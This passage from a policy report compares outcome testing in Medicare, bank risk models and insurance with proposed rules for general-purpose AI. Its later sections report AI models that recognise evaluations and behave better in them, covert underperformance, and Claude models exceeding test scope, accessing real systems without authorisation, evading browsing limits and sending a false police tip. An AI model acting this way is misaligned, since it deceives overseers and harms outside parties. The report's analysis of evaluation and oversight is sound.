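A separate 2024 regulation requires plans to post yearly prior authorization figures on their websites. The first set, for 2025, was due by 31 March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the figures from six Medicare Advantage insurers with 25 million members, 69 percent of the total. On average, they denied 12 percent of standard requests and 10 percent of urgent ones, and reversed 67 percent of the standard denials that patients appealed. Standard denial rates ranged from 5 percent at Elevance to 17 percent at UnitedHealth.

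KFF weighted the figures behind the 12 percent denial rate by membership, while the 7.7 percent rate for 2024 counts every request equally. Weighting by membership gives more influence to UnitedHealth, whose many members generate few requests each, so the higher rate does not mean that denials have risen since 2024.

Plans also do not have to publish the number of requests, and percentages can mislead without it. KFF's data for 2024 include both.

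| 2024 | Requests per member | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth denied requests for approval at three times Elevance's rate, but members of the two insurers had the same chance of a denial. An insurer could lower its denial rate without covering any more care by requiring approval for routine care that it always approves.

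The published figures also combine all types of care, so UnitedHealthcare's increase went unnoticed. CMS is running a pilot in 2026 to collect data by plan and service, and expects to require it from all plans in 2027. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* recommended that CMS go further and collect a record of each request, including the type of care and the contractor that handled it. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and its next update is due on 7 December 2026. Those records would let CMS compare naviHealth with other contractors every year, but they would not show when a reviewer had used a prediction.

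## Bank regulators' tests of risk models

Banks' risk models are easier to check than Medicare denials because a bank later learns how much it lost, while nobody knows how many of the denials that patients never appealed were wrong. For traded investments, the bank learns its loss the next day. Bank regulators have relied on comparing predicted losses with actual ones since the 1990s, and have combined this test with rules on how banks manage their models.

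### The 2011 guidance

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7. It covers any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into a numerical estimate. Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means that informed people with no stake in a model look for its faults and have enough influence to get them fixed.

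Suppose a lender called Calloway Bank uses a model to predict which small businesses will default on their loans within a year. Staff who did not build the model have to validate it in three ways. They first check its conceptual soundness, meaning its design, assumptions and data. If the developers used only loans from 2012 to 2019, a validator should object that those years contain no US recession.

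Once the model is in use, bank staff monitor it by checking that the data and code are still correct, comparing its estimates with another model's, and tracking overrides, the cases where a loan officer ignores the model. If overrides consistently turn out better than the model's predictions, the model probably needs revision.

The remaining part, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with results. Calloway's model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 260 do. If defaults were independent, chance would typically move the total by only about 14, so 260 would be strong evidence against the model. But businesses tend to fail together in a bad year, so the validators have to work out whether the model omits something important or the economy was unusually weak. The regulators set no limit on the error, so each bank chooses its own.

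The guidance is therefore a process rule under which banks run outcome tests on their own models. Those tests measure accuracy rather than fairness. Calloway's model could predict the total number of defaults exactly while overestimating the risk for Black borrowers and underestimating it for white borrowers, and a validator who checked only the total would approve it.

The regulators expected staff who use a model to be less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. They told banks to review every model at least once a year and to reject any model whose faults were too severe to fix.

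### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but is less demanding of banks.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is meant for | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
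| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that applies theory to produce estimates | Only complex ones |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the bank thinks appropriate |
| Use before validation | When a lack of data or a similar limit prevents validation | Also when the business need is urgent |

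The largest change may be in how examiners can use the guidance. In 2011 the regulators called its contents "supervisory expectations", and an examiner could have criticised Calloway just for not validating its default model. The regulators now say that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". An examiner can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, but that usually means waiting until the problem is serious.

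The new guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It covers Calloway's default model, even if the model uses machine learning, but not a chatbot that writes the summary on which a loan officer bases a decision. The agencies say they excluded these systems because they are new and changing quickly. That is a good argument against detailed rules, but it is also a reason to monitor the systems more closely. Banks must decide what controls to apply to them.

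The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, promised a public request for information on banks' use of AI. The agencies were still planning it on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's note.

In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after the wording of a recent executive order. The OCC suggests that a bank base its controls on the harm a system could do and the authority it has, rather than on how advanced it is. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. The framework covers testing, monitoring and human approval but sets no requirements for banks (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super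 Intelligence*, 2026).

### How the Basel backtest works

Regulators wrote their own test for models of trading losses and attached a penalty. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, sets standards that its members then put into national law. In the 1990s it let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. Capital is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. A bank needs less capital if it estimates its risk to be lower, so it has a reason to underestimate.

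The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) was meant to counter this. Each day the bank calculates its value at risk (VaR), a loss that it expects to exceed on only one day in a hundred. If Calloway's VaR is $10 million and it loses $12 million the next day, the supervisor counts one exception. Every quarter the bank counts its exceptions over the previous 250 trading days, and the total determines a multiplier that the regulator applies to the bank's estimate of risk.

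| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier, 1996 version | Multiplier, current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Yellow (now "amber") | 5 to 9 | 3.40 to 3.85 | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The multiplier applies to losses over a period longer than a day, originally ten days. If Calloway estimates its ten-day risk at $30 million, it needs $90 million of capital in the green zone. With seven exceptions, the 1996 multiplier is 3.65 and the requirement rises to $109.5 million. In the red zone, the requirement is $120 million.

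#### How often the test is wrong

An accurate model should have an average of 2.5 exceptions in 250 days, but luck matters. If each day has the same probability *p* of an exception, and one day's result does not affect another's, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

$$P(k)=\binom{250}{k}p^k(1-p)^{250-k}$$

For an accurate model, *p* is 0.01, and the chance of five or more exceptions in a year, which put the model outside the green zone, is 10.8 percent. A model that covers only 98 percent of days has twice as many exceptions on average, but it still has a 43.9 percent chance of being in the green zone.

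The table shows several models' chances of falling in each zone, using figures from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The second and last columns were calculated for this report, assuming that trading results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The last column is the bank's estimate times its average multiplier under the 1996 rules, divided by the true risk.

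| Days the model really covers | Underestimate of risk | Green | Yellow | Red | Average capital, as a multiple of true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 0% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% | 3.05 |
| 98% | 12% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% | 2.93 |
| 97% | 19% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% | 2.94 |
| 96% | 25% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% | 2.89 |
| 95% | 29% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% | 2.79 |

The penalties cancel most, but not all, of the capital a bank saves by underestimating its risk. The multiplier can rise by only a third, so even at the maximum, a bank that reports less than three-quarters of its true risk needs less capital than an honest bank in the green zone. The current version has the same limit. This calculation leaves out the supervisor's strongest sanction, which is to stop the bank from using its model.

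The bank also benefits from delays in detection. *Strategic under reporting of bank risk*, an academic study of this incentive, notes that exceptions may take a long time to appear, and that by then the bank may be able to raise capital in better market conditions. If prices stay calm, nobody detects the underestimate.

The Committee chose three zones because no single cutoff would both clear nearly all accurate models and catch nearly all bad ones. In the yellow zone, the bank has to prove that its model is sound, or the supervisor will normally raise the multiplier. This resembles Huang and Hooker's "insufficient information" result for Colorado's insurers, except that here the uncertain result usually costs the firm money. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic, apart from rare cases where a single sudden change in the markets causes many exceptions.

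The Committee also had to decide what counts as a loss. A bank's actual result includes customer fees and profits from trades made during the day, and steady fee income can hide losses that the model should have predicted. A hypothetical result assumes that the bank kept the previous evening's investments unchanged. Banks must now calculate both and use whichever gives more exceptions. This leaves banks less room to choose a favorable measure than Colorado's life insurers wanted when they asked to select their own outcomes.

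### What happened in 2007 and 2008

The financial crisis severely tested this system. In the third quarter of 2007, UBS, a large Swiss bank, had 16 exceptions at the 99 percent level, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. An accurate model would average fewer than one a quarter. Credit Suisse had seven that quarter, after two in the first half of the year.

UBS's exceptions in 2007 were its first since 1998. An accurate model would have produced about 20 from 1999 to 2006, and the chance of it producing none is less than one in 100 million. Either the bank's risk estimates were much too high in those years, or other income was offsetting its losses. The backtest penalises banks only for too many exceptions, so UBS stayed in the green zone.

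UBS was not unusual. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) compared the VaR estimates of several large US banks with their trading results. The banks overestimated their risk before and after the crisis, but during it they had too many exceptions, and these came in clusters. The Committee's probabilities assume that one day's result does not affect the next, and clusters violate that assumption. Clustered exceptions are also more dangerous than isolated ones, because a bank that loses heavily for several days in a row has no time to rebuild its capital.

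Regulators could reasonably have expected banks to avoid part of this failure. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (2014), an earlier version of the study, O'Brien and Szerszen also built their own models from the banks' revenues. The models that adjust quickly when markets become more volatile had fewer exceptions in the crisis than the banks' models, and those exceptions did not cluster.

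Supervisors had less reason to blame the banks in 2020. When the pandemic began, markets were often far more volatile than in 2008, and banks again had many exceptions. The Federal Reserve (2021) found that alternative models would have had about as many. Banks also earned more from trading during each day than they lost on the investments they held at its start. Supervisors cannot tell from a count of exceptions whether a model is flawed or markets were unusually volatile, so they need an alternative model for comparison.

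The test also gave little warning. *Subprime Crisis* (2008), a report by the SFBC, the Swiss bank regulator of the time, investigated why UBS had lost so much on investments tied to risky American mortgages. It looked for the causes mainly in the period before August 2007, when the backtest had been clean for years. The trade magazine article *Exceptions to the rule* concludes that exceptions cannot predict which banks will fail. By the time they appear, the bank has already lost the money, and a higher multiplier then increases the capital it must hold when capital is hardest to raise.

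### JPMorgan's new model

In January 2012 JPMorgan, the largest US bank, changed the VaR model for a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The London office that ran the portfolio had been exceeding its risk limits. The new model roughly halved the measured risk, bringing the office back under its limits, and the traders kept adding to their positions. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May and lost about $6.2 billion on the portfolio that year. The case became known as the "London Whale", after a trader's nickname.

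A bank task force reported in 2013 that staff had run the new model through a series of spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula also mistakenly divided the change in a price or rate by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. A move from 100 to 110 therefore counted as 4.8 percent instead of 9.5 percent, which made the markets look half as volatile as they were.

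SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months, and it covered this situation closely. In it, the Federal Reserve and OCC had told banks that spreadsheets were especially prone to error and that a bank should test an old model and its replacement against actual results before switching. The bank's reviewers had approved the model, and the people who gained from the lower figure had little reason to question it. The problem was weak compliance rather than a gap in the guidance. Coglianese and Lazer expect this failure when a rule leaves planning to the firm.

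A backtest would have been slow to reveal the fault. The new estimate was about half the old one, so exceptions should have appeared quickly once prices moved, but the portfolio was already large by then. A supervisor would have found the fault sooner by asking why measured risk fell by half while the positions grew, which requires comparing two figures but no statistical analysis.

### Loan defaults and the capital floor

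Most of a bank's risk comes from loans, and comparing a loan model's predictions with outcomes takes much longer. A borrower can default years after receiving a loan, and defaults are rare in good years. In their 2011 guidance, regulators still told banks to backtest these models, and to watch early warning signs while the data accumulated.

Since 2007, under the Basel II standards, many banks have used their own estimates of default risk to set the capital they hold against loans. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, the economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied how this worked in Germany. Banks there moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the banks' models with loans still under the regulator's fixed formula.

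Banks reported lower default risk for loans under their models than for other loans, but more of the borrowers under the models defaulted. Banks that stood to save more capital underestimated the risk by more. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their staff knew the loans were riskier than the models indicated. The higher interest is stronger evidence of deliberate underestimation than the exceptions of 2007, because a market crash can surprise an honest bank, but it is hard to explain why a bank would charge more for loans it believed were safer.

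In December 2017 the Basel Committee responded to doubts about banks' models by setting a floor. The total a bank uses for its risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5 percent of the total under the regulator's standard formula, even if the bank's own models produce a lower figure. Suppose a bank's only assets are $1 billion in loans to companies. The standard formula requires capital of 8 percent, or $80 million. The bank's model rates the loans as much safer and produces a requirement of $36 million. The floor would raise that requirement to $58 million.

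The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a bad model, and regulators don't have to prove that the model is bad. This helps when defaults take years to appear and when some banks may be underestimating risk deliberately. But if Calloway's loans really are safe, the bank holds $22 million more capital than the risk requires, and it has a reason to replace them with riskier loans that the standard formula treats the same way. A 2010 US law had already set a stricter floor for the largest American banks, which must meet the standard requirement even if their models suggest a lower one. In 2026 the US agencies proposed to simplify the rules for these banks (the OCC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026)).

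### Inferring race in car loans

Backtests protect banks and their depositors. Federal agencies have used a different test to protect borrowers. It is based on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which bars lenders from discriminating by race. The act's rules also generally stop lenders from asking about race, except for mortgages, where federal law requires them to record it.

The best-known test outside mortgages involved Ally, one of the largest US car lenders. Ally bought loans from car dealers. It set each borrower's interest rate based on credit risk, then let the dealer add a markup. In December 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Justice Department accused Ally of letting dealers charge Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers higher markups than white ones. The agencies had no record of borrowers' race, so they estimated it from surnames and addresses with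 BISG, the older version of the method that Washington, D.C., later used. Ally agreed to pay $80 million to borrowers and an $18 million penalty. The average extra cost was between $200 and $300 over the life of a loan.

The agencies tested only the markup, which avoided part of the argument over which factors to adjust for. Ally's own rate already accounted for the borrower's credit, so good credit could not justify a lower markup. Lenders replied that the agencies should also have adjusted for the size and length of the loan, the dealer's location and competing offers. Some of these could be legitimate reasons for a different markup, but adjusting for others could have hidden unequal treatment by dealers.

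The agencies brought similar cases between 2014 and 2016, including ones against the lending arms of Honda and Toyota. Those two companies agreed to cut the markup that dealers could add. This was sensible because it limited how unequally dealers could treat customers without requiring anyone to know a customer's race.

The dispute centred on the race estimates. Two mortgage studies cited by Xin and colleagues supported the critics by finding that BISG exaggerated the gaps between groups, but later work on lending also found cases where it understated them. The critics were right that the size of Ally's gap was uncertain, but they could not show that it was zero.

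Compensation made the errors more serious because Ally's money had to go to particular people, some of whom were probably white. Republican staff on the House Financial Services Committee attacked the method in 2015. In 2018 Congress cancelled the CFPB's guidance on car loans.

The federal government has since turned against disparate impact, the legal theory behind such tests. A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another without a sufficient business reason, even if nobody intended the harm. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing rules based on disparate impact. That July the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for it in banks. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to state in its rules that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact.

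The OCC's April 2026 bulletin also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance. Examiners can still pursue intentional discrimination, but a lender's overall gap, even if measured accurately, would no longer be enough for a case. The agencies still have the data to measure gaps in mortgages, where lenders record race and it doesn't have to be estimated.

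## Rules for general-purpose AI

Bank regulators left generative AI out of their 2026 model guidance because it was new and changing quickly, but lawmakers have begun to write rules for the models themselves. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can write code, summarise a medical file or operate a web browser, and its developer doesn't choose most of its uses. Larkfield's pricing formula produces only premiums, so a regulator testing its outcomes knows what to collect. A general-purpose model has no such single output, and lawmakers have mostly responded with process rules. Some of these rules also require tests, but the developer usually decides what counts as passing.

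### Laws already passed

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Every developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour), reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

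The Act does not set a minimum performance level for models in these evaluations. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply, lists four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. The code sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk. Each signatory writes and justifies its own criteria, which the Commission can challenge.

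California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk and what thresholds they use. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The law requires no particular test. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a developer with a vague framework is less likely to be fined. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

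New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar design and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the department that wrote New York's guidance on insurers' AI. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

### The federal bills

Congress has passed nothing comparable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the Trump administration abandoned President Biden's focus on AI risks and set out to remove regulation it considered burdensome. A June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, could have overridden the three state laws, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

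Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned part of that draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on 23 July. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) lists the bill's main duties: transparency reports before a model's release, incident reports, and independent verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill would still have displaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

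*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act, which Trahan put forward without Obernolte, with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who had released an outline in November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

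| Law or proposal | Main process duties | Required test | Who sets the pass mark | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Documentation, risk management, incident reports | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Developer, subject to challenge by the Commission | Act in force, code voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports | None specified | Developer | In force |
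| New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports | None specified | Developer | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Transparency and incident reports | Assessment by independent verifiers | No binding federal standard | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Assessment by independent verifiers | Regulator, when it grants approval | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Human oversight, limits on the pace of development | Testing by government evaluators inside companies | Government | Discussion draft |

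SAFE is the only one of the six bills that would have the government both run the tests and write the standards. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, a long time given how often developers release new models. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They also report that a White House task force has told developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, so developers may face outside audits before Congress votes on any of these bills.

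### Which harm, how small, compared with what

A regulator setting an outcome standard for a general-purpose model would have to specify the same three things that Washington, D.C., left out of its definition of fair premiums. Suppose a fictional developer, Fenwick AI, has built a model that can operate a computer for hours without supervision.

The regulator has to decide which harm to measure, and legislators have mostly defined the worst one. Under the state laws, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nobody can count such events before Fenwick releases its model, and ideally none will occur afterwards. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, the June federal draft left out the words "single incident", which would bring in harm spread over many small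 events. That definition is closer to the harm in Larkfield's $180 gap, where no single customer loses much.

The regulator could instead count minor failures that might lead to a catastrophe, such as the model breaking into a computer without permission. These happen often enough to measure. But nobody knows how many minor failures correspond to one catastrophe, so a limit on them would be based on a guess.

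None of the laws sets a maximum level of risk. A failure rate also means little until the regulator knows how often people use the model. If Fenwick's model carries out 50 million tasks a day and fails once in a million tasks, it fails 50 times a day. That might be tolerable if each failure is a badly worded email, but not if it is a break-in at a hospital.

Finally, an outcome test must specify what the model is compared with. Fenwick's model could be safer than a person doing the same job but more dangerous than the company's previous model. The conditions of the test also matter. In one evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases were off. According to Anthropic's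 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

The observed rate is 21 percent, but with so few runs the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent. Whether a regulator should use this rate is debatable. Anthropic could argue that customers get a model with safeguards. A critic could answer that safeguards sometimes fail, and that anyone who stole the model could remove them. They would be disagreeing about whether to adjust for safeguards, much as insurers and advocates disagree about adjusting for credit scores.

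### Three million clean runs

Pre-release tests work poorly for rare failures even after the regulator has made these choices. Suppose Fenwick runs its model *n* times, each run independent of the others, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

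$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Runs with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 43 | about 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Even if AISI had seen no unsanctioned actions in its 43 runs, it could not have ruled out a rate of one in twenty. To show a rate below one in a million, Fenwick needs about three million runs with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

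At a hypothetical $5 a run, three million runs would cost $15 million, which a leading developer could afford. Making the runs independent is harder. If Fenwick writes 500 scenarios, runs each one 6,000 times, and finds that the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, it has evidence from 500 situations and can rule out only failure rates above 0.6 percent. Someone also has to recognise each failure, which is easy for a wrong sum and difficult for a subtle flaw planted in a long computer program.

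Insurers don't have this problem because their losses are common. About 15 percent of the drivers in D.C.'s data had claims, so a sample of 1,000 drivers is enough to estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. Insurers also don't need to invent scenarios, because their customers have real accidents. They pay the claims themselves, so they have records of nearly all the losses that affect their prices.

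### Models that recognise tests

The arithmetic above assumes that the model behaves in a test as it would in use. Suppose Fenwick's model recognises a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it fails in the rest as often as it would in real use, *n* clean runs only show that

$$p\lesssim\frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}$$

If the model recognises 90 percent of the tests, Fenwick needs 30 million clean runs to show a rate below one in a million, and no number of runs is enough if it recognises all of them.

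Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one random example of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

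There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. In their tests, it cut the rate of such behaviour by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this reasoning itself lowered the rate. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, and the test scores cannot show how much.

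Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. A test can also mislead if a model deliberately underperforms. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without disclosing it.

### Counting incidents afterwards

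The alternative is to count harms that have already happened. Anthropic has published the most detailed attempt so far, but most of its cases come from tests rather than customers' use, so the distinction between tests before release and harms after it is not always clear.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left the models connected to the open internet. A model that believes it is being tested can therefore also cause harm by treating real computers as part of an exercise.

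Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it thought the model could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company discovered the fourth case in August while assembling records for METR, a non-profit evaluation group. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

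| Transcripts counted | Number | Serious cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluations in the first search | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All transcripts in the second search | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The failure rate varies by a factor of more than 2,500 depending on which transcripts count as chances to fail. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably offered no such chance, so the lowest rate, which counts them all, is the least informative. D.C.'s draft request for claims data had a similar weakness because it did not ask how many drivers had no claims. A regulator of AI models would need to decide in advance which transcripts count, because a developer that chose them afterwards could report almost any rate it wanted.

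The second search may also have missed some cases. It found all four known cases, but a search that catches only 47 percent of cases would do that about 5 percent of the time. The known cases may have been easier to find than any that remain, since an earlier search had already found most of them.

A month later, Anthropic reported less serious behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In some cases Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others it submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or a fee that protected some data, or used URL shorteners to avoid limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company said the impact had been minimal and that it had notified each agency. Fortune reported in October that in one case a Claude model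 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

Much of this would probably fall outside California's reporting duty. SB 53 mostly defines a critical safety incident by actual death, injury or catastrophic harm, with an exception for some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was broader. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute commentary, counts four triggers for a report. Three require no harm, and one of those is any loss of control over a model. The commentary interprets this trigger as covering every model that escapes from its test environment, and recommends that Congress say so explicitly. Under that interpretation, developers would have to report the September cases within 72 hours.

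### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also makes a written case that its models are safe, similar to an insurer's rate filing. The August Risk Report divides its case about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, into eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. METR reviews these arguments much as a state actuary reviews a filing.

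METR's reviews have been critical. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR responded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." In the same period, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It sent METR a revised version on 3 March, before METR published its review, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble that version (METR 2026).

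*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's October assessment of the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

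For general-purpose AI, the reason a model is judged safe matters more than the judgment itself. Insurance actuaries can approve a rate for a year or more because driving does not change much in that time. If a model is safe mostly because it is not capable enough to do serious harm, the reason for approving it no longer holds once the next model is more capable.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but outsiders need to compare the old and new versions to judge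 whether the change loosened the standard.

#### What a reviewer without legal power can do

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing. For the November review, METR had extensive access to other internal data, and it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the redactions mattered to METR's conclusions. These terms are much better, but Anthropic still agreed to them voluntarily.

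In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that evaluators such as METR work inside AI companies, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). METR shares a research centre with some staff of AI companies, and some of its employees have close friends there. An accountant with such ties might not be allowed to audit the company. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants.

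The last objection is the strongest. A bank supervisor can raise a bank's capital requirement or forbid it to use a model, and Maryland's regulators could refuse Allstate's plan, but METR can only publish its opinion. The record doesn't support the claim that its reviews are worthless, because METR has repeatedly told the public that Anthropic's arguments were inadequate, but Anthropic decided for itself how to respond.

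### Leashes, standards and liability

Cary Coglianese, who developed the theory of management-based regulation with Lazer, applied it to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), written with Colton Crum. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed guardrails, which would also block useful applications that nobody has thought of yet. They prefer management-based rules, which they call "leashes", but stress that a leash protects people only while a human keeps a firm grip on it.

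By Coglianese and Lazer's two criteria, the argument for relying on developers' own plans is strong for general-purpose models. Catastrophic outcomes are too rare to measure, developers use different methods, and they know far more than any government about how their models work. But a developer's plan is least reliable when following it would be expensive, for example when a competitor is about to release a better model. The same weakness appeared in JPMorgan's new risk model and in Massachusetts's rules on toxic chemicals.

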